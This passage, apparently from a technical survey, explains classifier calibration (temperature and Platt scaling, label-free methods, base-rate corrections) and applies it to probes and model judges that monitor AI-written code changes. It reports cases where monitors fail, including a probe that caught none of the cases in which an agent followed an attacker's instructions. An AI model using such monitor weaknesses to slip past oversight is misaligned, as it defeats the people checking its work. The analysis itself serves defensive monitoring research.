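Temperature scaling sets $B=0$ and writes $A$ as $1/T$, so it fits only the temperature $T$. With more than two classes, it divides all of a case's logits by the same $T$. A $T$ above 1 lowers confidence, and a $T$ below 1 raises it. Because the correction has only one or two weights, a few hundred held-out cases are usually enough to fit it without adding much overconfidence.

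Users of language models know temperature as a setting that controls how varied the generated text is. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) notes that they usually set it by hand, whereas calibration requires fitting it to data.

### One number repairs the length but not the angle

In the worked example, the true weight vector has length 2, the fitted one has length 2.5, and the cosine between them is 0.9. The best-calibrated length is about 1.58, so the best temperature is $2.5/1.58 \approx 1.58$. (The length and the temperature match by coincidence.) A stated confidence of 90% has a logit of 2.20. Dividing that by 1.58 gives 1.39, the logit of the correct probability, 80%. The same temperature turns 60%, 75% and 99% into 56%, 67% and 95%, each within about a point of the true frequency.

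Correction doesn't change the direction of the weights, so the model still classifies 74% of cases correctly, compared with 78% for the true weights. The ranking of cases by probability also stays the same. Two code changes that both get a corrected probability of 80% might really be 67% and 92% likely to be harmless. The engineer should check the first by hand and skip the second, but any function of the fitted logit gives both the same probability.

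With more than two classes, temperature scaling keeps each case's top answer but can slightly reorder the cases by confidence.

### Calculating the correction from the angle

If the engineer knew the angle $\theta$ between the fitted and true weights, the length-and-angle formula would give the true frequency for every fitted logit. Li and Sur turn this into a method called angular calibration, which reports

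$$\hat f_{\text{ang}}(x)=\mathbb{E}_Z\!\left[\sigma\!\left(\|w_\star\|\left(\cos\theta\cdot\frac{\hat w^\top x}{\|\hat w\|}+\sin\theta\cdot Z\right)\right)\right],$$

where $Z$ is standard Gaussian noise. The formula mixes the model's prediction with noise. If the fitted direction is exactly right, there is no noise. If it is perpendicular to the true one, only noise remains, and every case gets the same probability, the overall frequency of the event.

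The angle is unknown, but Li and Sur use an existing method to estimate it from the training data. The method gives the square of the inner product between the fitted and true weights, so it doesn't give the sign, which shows whether the fitted weights point towards the true ones or away from them. A small held-out set is used to determine the sign by checking whether higher logits go with label 1. In a simulation with 1,000 training cases and 2,000 inputs, the estimated inner product was 0.436 and the true one 0.453. With 100 held-out labels, the sign was wrong in 0.89% of 5,000 trials.

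The estimate converges to the true angle when $n$ and $d$ grow together at a fixed ratio. Li and Sur prove that the calibration error then goes to zero at every level, even with more inputs than training cases. Their proof assumes Gaussian inputs with a known covariance. The method also requires the true link function, including the signal strength $\|w_\star\|$, which engineers rarely know.

The angular predictor reports the average true probability among all cases with the same fitted logit, and an average minimises the expected squared distance. Li and Sur prove that it is the best function of the fitted logit under any Bregman divergence from the true probabilities, a family that includes squared distance and the excess log loss. Calibration alone doesn't guarantee this, because always reporting the overall frequency is also calibrated.

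### When Platt scaling finds the same answer

Platt scaling doesn't need the angle or the strength of the signal. Li and Sur show that it converges to the angular predictor as the held-out set grows, provided that the true link is a Gaussian curve $\Phi(au+b)$ and Platt scaling uses the same curve. Averaging a Gaussian curve over Gaussian noise gives another, flatter Gaussian curve, so two numbers are enough to describe the correction. With the true weights rescaled to length 1 and their original length absorbed into $a$, the noise flattens the curve by the factor $r=(1+a^2\sin^2\theta)^{-1/2}$, and the two numbers are

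$$A=\frac{r\cos\theta}{\|\hat w\|},\qquad B=\frac{(r-1)\,b}{a}.$$

If the classes are balanced, $b=0$ and therefore $B=0$, so temperature scaling is enough. A sigmoid is close to a Gaussian curve, and this formula gives the same temperature, 1.58, for the worked example. In a simulation with a sigmoid link and unbalanced classes, the formula predicted $A=0.299$ and $B=-0.160$, while Platt scaling with 20,000 held-out labels gave $A=0.340$ and $B=-0.152$.

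With few labels, Platt scaling does worse. Li and Sur compared the methods on real inputs with simulated labels, so they knew the true probabilities. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for three sets of features from pretrained networks. The last column is for isotonic regression, which can fit any correction that never decreases as the score rises.

| Features | Uncorrected | Angular | Platt, 100 labels | Platt, 500 labels | Isotonic, 500 labels |
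|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images (CIFAR-10) | 12.4% | 2.0% | 5.6% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| News posts | 13.9% | 2.5% | 9.3% | 6.8% | 8.1% |
| Molecules | 13.9% | 1.3% | 2.4% | 1.8% | 2.9% |

The comparison gives angular calibration an advantage, because Li and Sur used the true angle when the estimate proved unstable on real inputs. Until someone finds a more stable estimate, Platt scaling is the practical choice.

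### Matching average confidence to accuracy

Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023), in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, instead propose setting the temperature $T$ so that the model's average confidence on the held-out cases equals its accuracy. Average confidence falls steadily as $T$ rises, so at most one temperature works, and repeatedly halving an interval finds it.

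On eight combinations of image network and dataset, expectation consistency and temperature scaling gave almost the same results:

| Network and dataset | Uncorrected ECE | Temperature scaling | Expectation consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 5.3% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | 7.9% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-100 | 19.9% | 5.3% | 4.8% |
| RepVGG-A2, CIFAR-100 | 5.3% | 4.6% | 4.4% |

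Temperature scaling and expectation consistency can give different temperatures when the labels don't follow a sigmoid. In one synthetic problem, the true probability is 50% for all logits between −1 and 1, and 0% or 100% outside that range. With 20 cases per input, their temperatures differ by about 30%. Expectation consistency had the lower ECE in all the synthetic problems that Clarté and colleagues studied, but only by about 0.01 points when the labels followed a sigmoid.

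Matching average confidence to average accuracy doesn't guarantee calibration at each confidence level. Suppose half of a model's answers have 60% confidence and are right 70% of the time, while the other half have 90% confidence and are right 80% of the time. Average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so expectation consistency leaves the model unchanged, with an ECE of ten points. Temperature scaling would set the temperature to about 1.4, which changes the two confidences to 57% and 82% and reduces the ECE to about eight points. Neither method can correct both errors, because neither can raise one confidence while lowering the other.

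### Choose the penalty for accuracy, then rescale

Temperature scaling sets the length of the weight vector, so an engineer can choose the ridge penalty solely for its effect on the vector's direction. In the random features model, rescaling leaves a calibration error of only about 0.1% at a reported confidence of 75%. Clarté and colleagues find that, in this model, choosing the penalty to minimize error rate or log loss gives very similar calibration after rescaling. They favour minimizing error rate, which also leaves less scatter among cases with the same reported confidence. Rescaling takes much less computation than averaging over many weight vectors, but it requires held-out labels.

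### Small held-out sets and models that need little correction

The fitted temperature depends on which cases happen to be held out. In the worked example, fitting on 100 labeled cases gives a $1/T$ within about 21% of the correct value two times out of three. Within that range, a stated 90% is corrected to between 75% and 84%, when the correct value is 80%. With 1,000 labeled cases, the range narrows to between 78% and 82%. Even 100 would usually improve this model, because its original error was ten points.

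If the model were already calibrated, the same procedure could only make it worse. With 100 labels, it would typically change a correct confidence of 90% to a value between 85% and 94%.

Cavus (2026), in *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?*, reports this problem in credit scoring. He trained up to 20 models on each of nine datasets and corrected them with Platt scaling, isotonic regression and beta calibration, a three-parameter method. The corrections helped on five datasets whose models were clearly miscalibrated. On two small datasets, with 1,000 and 1,319 applicants, the models were already well calibrated. Correcting them on only 200 to 264 held-out cases raised their ECE and made equally accurate models disagree more often about the same applicant.

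The test sets were just as small, which makes binned ECE unreliable, so its rise is weak evidence by itself. But the greater disagreement between models doesn't depend on bins, and it is consistent with Cavus's explanation that flexible corrections fit chance patterns in the held-out data. He found Platt scaling safer than the two more flexible methods.

A correction can also raise ECE while improving another measure, such as the Brier score. In *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026), temperature scaling raised a text classifier's ECE from 6.1 to 6.8 points but improved its Brier score from 0.772 to 0.767. An engineer should therefore compare the log loss or Brier score before and after correction, on cases not used to fit the temperature, and keep the original probabilities if the improvement is small enough to be noise.

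### Groups whose errors cancel

Errors that differ between groups can also cancel out in a held-out set. Suppose the payment monitor gives every change a 90% probability of being harmless, and the held-out set contains equal numbers of changes to code and to configuration files. If 80% of the code changes and all of the configuration changes are harmless, the monitor is calibrated on average and the best temperature is 1, but 90% is too high for code changes and too low for configuration changes. Correcting each group separately would fix this, but it would need enough labels from each.

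A single temperature can't correct the prompt-tuned vision-language models either, because it moves their confidence on tuned and new classes in the same direction. *Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2026) recommends reporting calibration separately for each test condition, because the overall figure can hide such differences.

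Labels can hide uncertainty. Suppose 70% of annotators consider a comment offensive, but the dataset records only the majority view. Fitting a temperature to such labels makes the model more confident than the annotators' opinions justify. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) measured calibration against the full distribution of human labels and found that a gap remained after temperature scaling in all nine combinations of model and data it tested. The gap was about 30 times larger for language than for images.

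### Corrections that don't carry over to new data

In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested whether a correction fitted on one task works on another. They asked eight small language models to judge answers in eight areas, including maths, programming and reading comprehension, and state the probability that each was correct. They compared corrections fitted on 24 labels from another task with corrections fitted on 16 labels from the task itself. For each transfer between tasks, they counted a correction as harmful if it raised the Brier score.

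| Correction | Source of labels | ECE | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 39% | – |
| Platt | Another task | 37% | 34% |
| Temperature | Another task | 28% | 13% |
| Platt | Same task | 26% | 12% |
| Temperature | Same task | 25% | 9% |

Fitting the correction on 16 labels from the task being tested worked better than fitting it on 24 labels from a different task, and fitting one parameter was safer than fitting two. Each test set had only 24 answers, so the individual ECE values are rough, but the averages cover 448 transfers. Four newer judges gave better probabilities before any correction, and Platt scaling fitted on another task made the probabilities worse in 55% of their transfers.

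A correction can fail even when the task and the classes stay the same. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) trained image networks to recognise broad categories such as "dog", then tested them on kinds of dog missing from the training data. On the largest dataset, based on ImageNet, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 91% on familiar kinds to 61% on new ones, but its average confidence fell only from 93% to 82%.

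They fitted a temperature on held-out images of the familiar kinds:

| Dataset | Familiar kinds, before | After | New kinds, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 2.5% | 1.4% | 21.7% | 17.8% |
| Animals | 4.5% | 2.2% | 27.6% | 19.6% |
| Man-made objects | 4.4% | 1.6% | 26.5% | 18.7% |
| Species photographs | 10.3% | 1.4% | 19.3% | 8.3% |

An engineer who tested only familiar kinds of images would see an ECE below 3% and might miss the larger calibration error on new kinds. A temperature fitted on the new kinds closes most of the gap, but using it requires knowing which images show something new. A standard novelty score, with its threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of familiar images, flagged at most 16% of the new ones.

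Confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones less well on the new kinds, and rescaling can't fix that. Predictions stayed calibrated for dogs, which had 117 kinds in the training data, but became most overconfident for categories with few kinds. More varied training data would therefore help with problems that a better temperature can't fix.

Networks lower their confidence when images are visibly damaged, but often not by enough. When Su and colleagues degraded familiar kinds of images until accuracy fell as much as it did on new kinds, average confidence fell by 17 points, compared with 10 on the new kinds. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of geospatial models, fitted a temperature on clear images and tested it under simulated cloud, where one model's expected calibration error was 40.0% before the correction and 40.3% after.

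### Correcting without labels

Labels are expensive in specialised fields, so several groups have tried to correct probabilities without them. Any such method must rely on some assumption. Afrin and Shihab prove this with two hypothetical worlds that look identical without labels, although an event has a probability of 25% in one and 75% in the other. A method that uses no labels must report the same probability in both, so it is off by at least 25 points in one of them.

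The usual assumption is that a second model is calibrated. For a post-trained language model, the obvious choice is its base model, which is often less accurate but better calibrated. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows when such a reference model guarantees an improvement.

In their example, the main model gives an event a probability of 10% in half of the cases and 70% in the other half, an average of 40%. The reference always gives 50% and is known to be calibrated, so the event must happen half the time, and the main model's average is 10 percentage points too low. The method makes the smallest change that brings the averages into agreement, raising the main model's probabilities to 20% and 80%. This lowers the expected squared error by exactly 0.01, whatever the true frequencies in the two groups are.

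The corrected reports may still be miscalibrated. If the true frequencies are 40% and 60%, for example, both are off by 20 points. Kong and colleagues prove that a guaranteed improvement is possible exactly when the two models can't both be calibrated. If both could be, the unlabelled data provide no reason to prefer any change. When the reference is somewhat miscalibrated, the guaranteed improvement shrinks and can disappear.

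The method was tested on three language models with about 8 billion parameters, using MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a multiple-choice exam. The table compares it with temperature scaling on labelled questions and with DACA, a label-free method from 2025.

| Model | Base | Post-trained | Temperature, with labels | DACA | Kong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 3.1% | 12.7% | 4.3% | 9.9% | 3.5% |
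| Llama 3.1 | 2.1% | 25.3% | 3.6% | 4.5% | 13.4% |
| Ministral 3 | 5.3% | 16.6% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 2.2% |

The method matched or beat the correction that uses labels for two models but removed only about half of Llama's error. Kong and colleagues attribute the weaker result for Llama to its base model, which gives low confidence to an unusually large share of its answers and so provides less information.

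DACA fits a temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities close to those of its base model, using only the questions where both models choose the same answer. The two models are equally accurate on these questions, so the base model's confidence is a reasonable target. When they choose different answers, the base model's confidence is not about the post-trained model's answer, and matching it can make the temperature far too high.

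*SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that DACA discards too many of the questions on which the base and post-trained models disagree. For the median model, these were about 29% of medical exam questions and 47% of maths questions. Adding back roughly half of them improved calibration, but adding all of them reduced the benefit. SupportCal therefore weights each of these questions by the product of two ratios. The first is the base model's probability for the post-trained model's answer, divided by its probability for its own answer. The second is the average of the same ratio over a few other base models. If the ratios are 0.8 and 0.5, the question gets a weight of $0.8\times0.5=0.4$.

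On the medical questions, the average ECE of 12 post-trained models was 6.7 points with DACA and 5.1 with SupportCal. SupportCal improved on DACA most for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, whose ECE was 50.4 points without correction, 9.2 with DACA and 2.9 with SupportCal. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, ECE was already down to 3.0 points with DACA, and it was 2.8 with SupportCal.

Luo and colleagues show that the weighted fit gives a finite temperature only if the base model, on average, assigns more probability to options with above-average logits in the post-trained model. Otherwise the best-fitting temperature is infinite, which makes every option equally likely.

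Other methods change the confidence signal itself. *BaseCal* (2026) uses the base model's confidence in the post-trained model's answer, obtained either by running the base model on that answer or by learning to predict the base model's internal signals. It beat the other label-free methods in 29 of 30 comparisons, but it roughly matched labelled temperature scaling on two datasets and did worse on the rest. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) uses the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true, and finds that labelled temperature scaling can improve the result further.

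Most of these tests use exam questions, where base models are usually well calibrated. The engineer's base model may not have been trained on payment server changes like the ones it has to judge, so its calibration on them is unknown. Kong and colleagues suggest first checking the reference model on a small labelled set. Going by Afrin and Shihab's results, 16 such labels might be enough to estimate the temperature roughly.

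## A classifier that reports on another model

The engineer's monitor could be a linear probe, a logistic regression that takes another model's internal activations as inputs. As the language model writes a change to the payment server, each of its layers produces a few thousand numbers. The probe uses the numbers from one layer to report the probability that the change is harmful.

Suppose the layer produces 4,096 numbers, as in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and the engineer has 6,000 labelled changes. With fewer than two changes per number, the classifier could almost certainly separate the changes even if their labels were random. The penalty or the stopping time therefore largely determines the reported probabilities.

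*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) fits probes for harmful behaviour with a ridge penalty at $C=1.0$, the default in a popular software library. It reports only the probes' AUROC, the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. With 6,000 examples, that setting corresponds to $\lambda = 1/6000$, but its effect depends on the scale of the activations. If a layer's activations are twice as large, weights half as large produce the same logits with a quarter of the penalty. The same setting can therefore produce a more confident probe at one layer than at another.

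### Training scores pile up at the margin

*A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (Lyu, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) calculates what happens to the scores of such a classifier. In its model, the two classes are Gaussian clouds centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and the rarer class makes up a share $\pi$ of the data. The paper studies the maximum-margin rule, which logistic regression approaches on separable data. Its weight vector has length 1, and the rule adds a constant $b$, the intercept, to every score.

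Let $y$ be $+1$ for the rarer class and $-1$ for the other, let $\rho$ be the cosine between the fitted direction and $\mu$, and let $G$ be a standard Gaussian variable. When $n$ and $d$ grow together, the scores in favour of the correct label behave like

$$\text{new cases: } \rho\|\mu\| + yb + G, \qquad \text{training cases: } \max\{\kappa,\ \rho\|\mu\| + yb + G\}.$$

On the training data, every score that would have fallen below the margin $\kappa$ sits exactly at $\kappa$. Scores on new cases still follow a bell curve, part of which lies on the wrong side of zero.

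Fitting can raise the training scores by an average squared amount of at most $(1-\rho^2)\,d/n$, and the maximum-margin rule uses all of it to raise the lowest scores. Raising the rarer class's scores uses little of this total because the class has few members. The rule therefore shifts the intercept against the rarer class and raises that class's training scores to compensate. The shift also applies to new cases, whose scores fitting has not raised.

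The table gives the solutions to these equations for $\|\mu\|=1$, 4,096 features and 6,000 examples. When the two classes are equally common, the best possible rule would misclassify 16% of new cases.

| Training set | Class | Training cases raised to the margin | New cases misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% harmful | Both | 48% | 29% |
| 10% harmful | Harmful | 95% | 73% |
| 10% harmful | Harmless | 29% | 6% |

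All three training error rates are zero. An engineer who looked only at the training data would see 600 harmful changes classified correctly and wouldn't know that the probe misses almost three quarters of new ones.

Lyu and colleagues found the same pattern in real features. They trained linear classifiers on 555 photographs of dogs and deer, using 512 features from an image network, and on 6,377 film reviews, using 768 features from the language model BERT. The rarer class made up 10% of the photographs and 2% of the reviews. In both cases, and also for measurements of gene activity in blood cells, the training scores fitted a bell curve cut off at the margin. The reviews were separable with more than eight examples per feature, so a probe can fit all its labels even when it has well over two examples per feature.

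### Imbalance and calibration

One remedy for the missed cases is to move the boundary until both classes have the same error rate, which would be 32% in the example with 10% harmful changes. This changes the intercept but not the direction of the weights. Lyu and colleagues prove that, after this correction, the Brier score gets worse as the rarer class gets rarer, the signal gets weaker or the data get scarcer. They checked numerically that the squared calibration error also rises with weaker signals and scarcer data if the rarer class makes up less than about a quarter of cases. In simulations and on the film reviews, greater imbalance made calibration worse.

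Part of this effect comes from moving the boundary. If $s$ is a case's score before the intercept, the model's true log-odds for the rarer class are

$$2\rho\|\mu\|\,s + \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

The corrected rule has an intercept of zero, so it reports 50% at $s=0$, where the true probability is $\pi$. If 10% of changes are harmful, then changes given a 50% probability of being harmful are harmful only 10% of the time. The correction makes the classifications fairer to the rarer class, but its probabilities don't account for how rare that class is.

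These results concern weights of length 1. A probe trained on separable data with a weak penalty usually has much longer weights, which adds the overconfidence described earlier.

### From equal classes to one case in a thousand

A probe trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless changes also overstates the probability of harm when harmful changes are rarer in use, even if it is perfectly calibrated on data with that balance. Suppose it reports 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. On the real server only one change in 1,000 is harmful, so the odds before seeing the report are 1 to 999 instead of 1 to 1. Multiplying these by 19 gives odds of 19 to 999, or a probability of about 1.9%.

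In general, if the share of harmful cases is $\pi_0$ in training and $\pi_1$ in use, the corrected logit is

$$\operatorname{logit}(p_1) = \operatorname{logit}(p_0) + \ln\frac{\pi_1}{1-\pi_1} - \ln\frac{\pi_0}{1-\pi_0}.$$

Going from equal classes to one in 1,000 subtracts 6.9 from every logit.

| Reported after training on equal classes | True probability, 1 in 100 harmful | True probability, 1 in 1,000 harmful |
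|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 16% | 1.9% |
| 99% | 50% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 91% | 50% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 91% |

If one change in 1,000 is harmful, the engineer's 20% threshold for checking a change by hand corresponds to an uncorrected report of 99.6%. The intercept in Platt scaling can correct reports for this base rate, but temperature scaling can't, because it leaves a report of 50% unchanged.

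The correction assumes that the probe was calibrated on data with equal numbers of harmful and harmless changes. If only 80% of the changes it rated 90% likely to be harmful in that data were harmful, the corrected probability would be 0.9% when the true one is 0.4%. The correction also assumes that harmful changes in use resemble the harmful ones in training, and that harmless changes resemble the harmless ones.

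Where these assumptions roughly hold, the calculation works well. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) tested one detector on three pools of data. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that were positive, averaged 95.5% on two pools made up mostly of positives. On a third pool with 10.5% positives, Bayes' rule predicted a precision of 17.7%, and the measured value was 18.3%.

A change in the type of harmless case can matter as much as a change in the base rate. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested detectors that read records of an AI agent's actions. One detector, a logistic regression, had an AUROC of 0.879, but its precision would be 7.6% if 2% of sessions were attacks and 0.4% if 0.1% were. It flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions and 39% of harmless sessions designed to be difficult. At a 2% attack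 rate, its precision would therefore be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all difficult. Correcting the intercept can't account for this difference, because the scores within the harmless class have changed.

Published tests rarely show the effect of rarity. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the cases in the mixed test sets of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, and none of these evaluations varied the share. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors that try to predict bad behaviour, does report precision at a chosen base rate:

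$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\cdot\text{detection rate}}{\pi\cdot\text{detection rate} + (1-\pi)\cdot\text{false-alarm rate}}.$$

The engineer still has to know the base rate, $\pi$. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how to estimate an overall rate from an imperfect judge's verdicts by using its error rates on cases that people have labelled. When the event is rare, a small mistake in those error rates can change the estimate greatly. Suppose a detector catches 77.1% of harmful changes and flags 19.2% of harmless ones. If the engineer puts the false-alarm rate at 18.7%, half a percentage point too low, the estimated base rate rises from 0.1% to almost 1%.

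*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) therefore advises reporting precision over a range of plausible base rates. It also suggests running checks only at high-value decision points, where attacks may be more common.

### Measured calibration of probes

The closest published match to the engineer's probe is in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026). Its probes use a language model's activations to estimate the probability that a medical answer is correct. Each probe had between 2,304 and 4,096 features and was trained on 800 examples with $C=1.0$. Because there were more features than examples, a linear probe could have separated the training examples under nearly any labeling.

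| Model | Error rate of the probe | ECE of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 36.0% | 26.8% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 30.5% | 22.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 26.5% | 19.4% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 26.0% | 19.9% |

The ECE is about three quarters of the error rate for every model. In the limit for separable data the two are equal, so these probes were most of the way to that limit even with the default penalty. These test cases had the same textbook style as the training data. When Mishra and colleagues rewrote the questions as patients' messages, clinical notes or casual posts, the ECE was between 26 and 40 points.

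Platt scaling on 100 held-out examples reduced the average ECE over all four styles from 34.1 to 13.5 points. Mishra and colleagues point out that only one of the 16 combinations of model and style had an ECE below five points after scaling. But they measured this ECE on just 100 cases in ten bins. A perfectly calibrated probe whose reports spread evenly from 0 to 1 would score about ten points by chance on this test. Much of the error that remains after scaling could therefore be noise, although the large errors before it are real.

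Other probes have done much better. The probes for machine-written text in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) had an ECE of at most one point on every subset tested. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) found its nonlinear safety probes reasonably well calibrated. Some good results may be due to an easy task, because a classifier that is wrong in 1% of cases can report 100% confidence every time and still have an ECE of one point.

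Probes can also report probabilities that are too low. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained probes on synthetic conversations to recognise high-stakes requests. On most of the test data, the probes' reported probabilities were lower than the share of conversations that GPT-4o, which supplied the labels, rated high-stakes.

### Measured calibration of model judges

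The engineer could instead ask a second language model to judge each change. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to estimate the probability that a judge's verdict is right: the judge's stated confidence, the level of agreement among ten repeated verdicts, and a probe on the judge's activations. The researchers trained the probes to minimise squared error on more than 10,000 verdicts. The table averages the ECE over six judges.

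| Test | Stated confidence | Agreement among ten verdicts | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a known solution | 13.4% | 16.5% | 4.2% |
| Human preferences | 16.4% | 16.8% | 6.6% |
| JudgeBench (new to the probe) | 16.2% | 19.0% | 8.5% |
| RewardBench (new to the probe) | 4.0% | 8.2% | 12.9% |

The squared loss alone probably doesn't explain why these probes did so much better than the medical ones, since log loss is also a proper loss. These probes also had more than ten times as many training examples.

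The probes were underconfident on RewardBench. Radharapu and colleagues attribute this to the probes' conservative estimates on an easy test, where the judges are usually right and their high stated confidence is justified. A change in base rate would also make the probes underconfident, because they learned their intercept on tests where the judges were right less often.

Judges tend to be overconfident on harder material, and *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) examines this in 14 models on JudgeBench. Afrin and Shihab tested eight small judges and found an average Brier score of 0.414 before correction, which is worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

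Specialised safety classifiers can also report miscalibrated confidence. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the best-calibrated model for recognising unsafe text had an average ECE of 8.75 points. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, two of the most accurate models, were less well calibrated. The paper also counts mistakes made with more than 90% confidence, which matter more to an engineer than a small error near 50%.

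### How many labels it takes to check a report

Suppose the engineer wants to check that changes with a corrected report of 95% are harmful 95% of the time. The observed share among $m$ such changes has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.95\times0.05/m}$. For a standard error of one percentage point,

$$m = \frac{0.95\times0.05}{0.01^2} = 475.$$

The observed share will then usually be within two points of the true one, which is enough to distinguish 95% from 90% but not from 94%.

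Labelling 475 changes at $200 each costs $95,000, but finding 475 changes with a report of 95% is harder. If the reports are right, about 451 of those changes are harmful. If one change in 1,000 is harmful, the engineer needs about 451,000 changes to find that many, even if the probe reports 95% for every harmful change. If it reports 95% for only a tenth of the harmful changes, the engineer needs about 4.5 million changes.

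The changes that the probe classifies as safe cost more to check. When an event is rare, the relative standard error of its measured frequency is about one divided by the square root of the number of events found. Measuring a frequency of 0.1% to within a fifth of its value therefore takes about 25 harmful changes, which means labeling 25,000 changes at a cost of $5 million. The engineer could instead try only to rule out a rate above 0.1%. Finding no harmful changes in a sample of about 3,000 would do this with 95% confidence, but the sample will probably contain a harmful change unless the true rate is far below 0.1%.

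Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, shows that certifying a false-alarm rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent harmless cases. One of the paper's four tests had only 23, too few to certify any threshold at that level.

Repeated attempts at one task don't count as independent cases. They also give the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. If each of ten attempts independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 40%.

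Human labels add errors of their own. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) explains that people miss more positive cases when positives are rare. Several labellers working under the same conditions tend to make the same mistakes, so a majority vote doesn't remove them. If reviewers wrongly mark even one harmless change in 1,000 as harmful, they roughly double the apparent base rate.

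The engineer can save labels by testing on a set with many known harmful changes and then correcting for the base rate. This again assumes that harmful and harmless changes each look the same in the test as in use. Another check takes less work. Afrin and Shihab prove that the ECE is at least the difference between the average report and the overall frequency of the event. If a probe's reports average 20% on a server where 0.1% of changes are harmful, its ECE is at least 19.9 points. A small difference doesn't prove that the probe is calibrated.

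### When a ranking is enough

Some uses of a monitor don't need probabilities. An engineer who has time to check 20 changes a day should check the 20 with the highest scores, whether the probe reports 95% or 1.9% for them. Correcting the base rate or the temperature doesn't change how the changes are ranked.

A probe can also act as a first filter that passes suspicious cases to a language model, which needs more compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes earlier work in which this combination performed almost as well as the language model alone and used little more compute than the probe.

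A classifier with a high AUROC can still rank its highest-scoring cases badly, because AUROC averages over all pairs of cases. In one test by Gao, a probe on an AI agent's activations had an AUROC of 0.922. But at a threshold meant to allow false alarms in 5% of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out an attacker's instructions.

A classifier's ranking of examples may not carry over to new data either. Abbasi and colleagues trained five detectors on one collection of agent sessions, and none of them ranked sessions from a second collection better than chance. A language-model monitor not trained on either collection reached an AUROC of 0.93 on the second. But if 2% of sessions were attacks, fewer than one in ten of its alerts would have been correct.

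An automatic alarm needs a threshold as well as a ranking, and a threshold can fail on new kinds of input even when the ranking remains partly useful. For Llama 3, the cutoff that best separated right from wrong medical answers was 0.64 for textbook questions, 0.97 for patients' messages and 0.04 for casual posts, while the AUROC fell only from 0.81 to between 0.70 and 0.73. Gao's thresholds, set for a 10% false-alarm rate, gave three monitors false-alarm rates of 19 to 20% on new tasks.

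When every case has the same costs, the engineer doesn't need probabilities and can choose the threshold with the lowest total cost on labelled cases, weighted to match the real base rate. If the costs vary, a single threshold isn't enough. The $200 check is worthwhile above a 20% chance of harm for a change that could lose $1,000, but above 0.02% for one that could lose $1 million. The 0.02% threshold is a fifth of the base rate, so the engineer could skip the check only if the probe gave strong and accurate evidence that the change was safe. Measuring a frequency of 0.02% to within a fifth of its value would take about 125,000 labelled changes.
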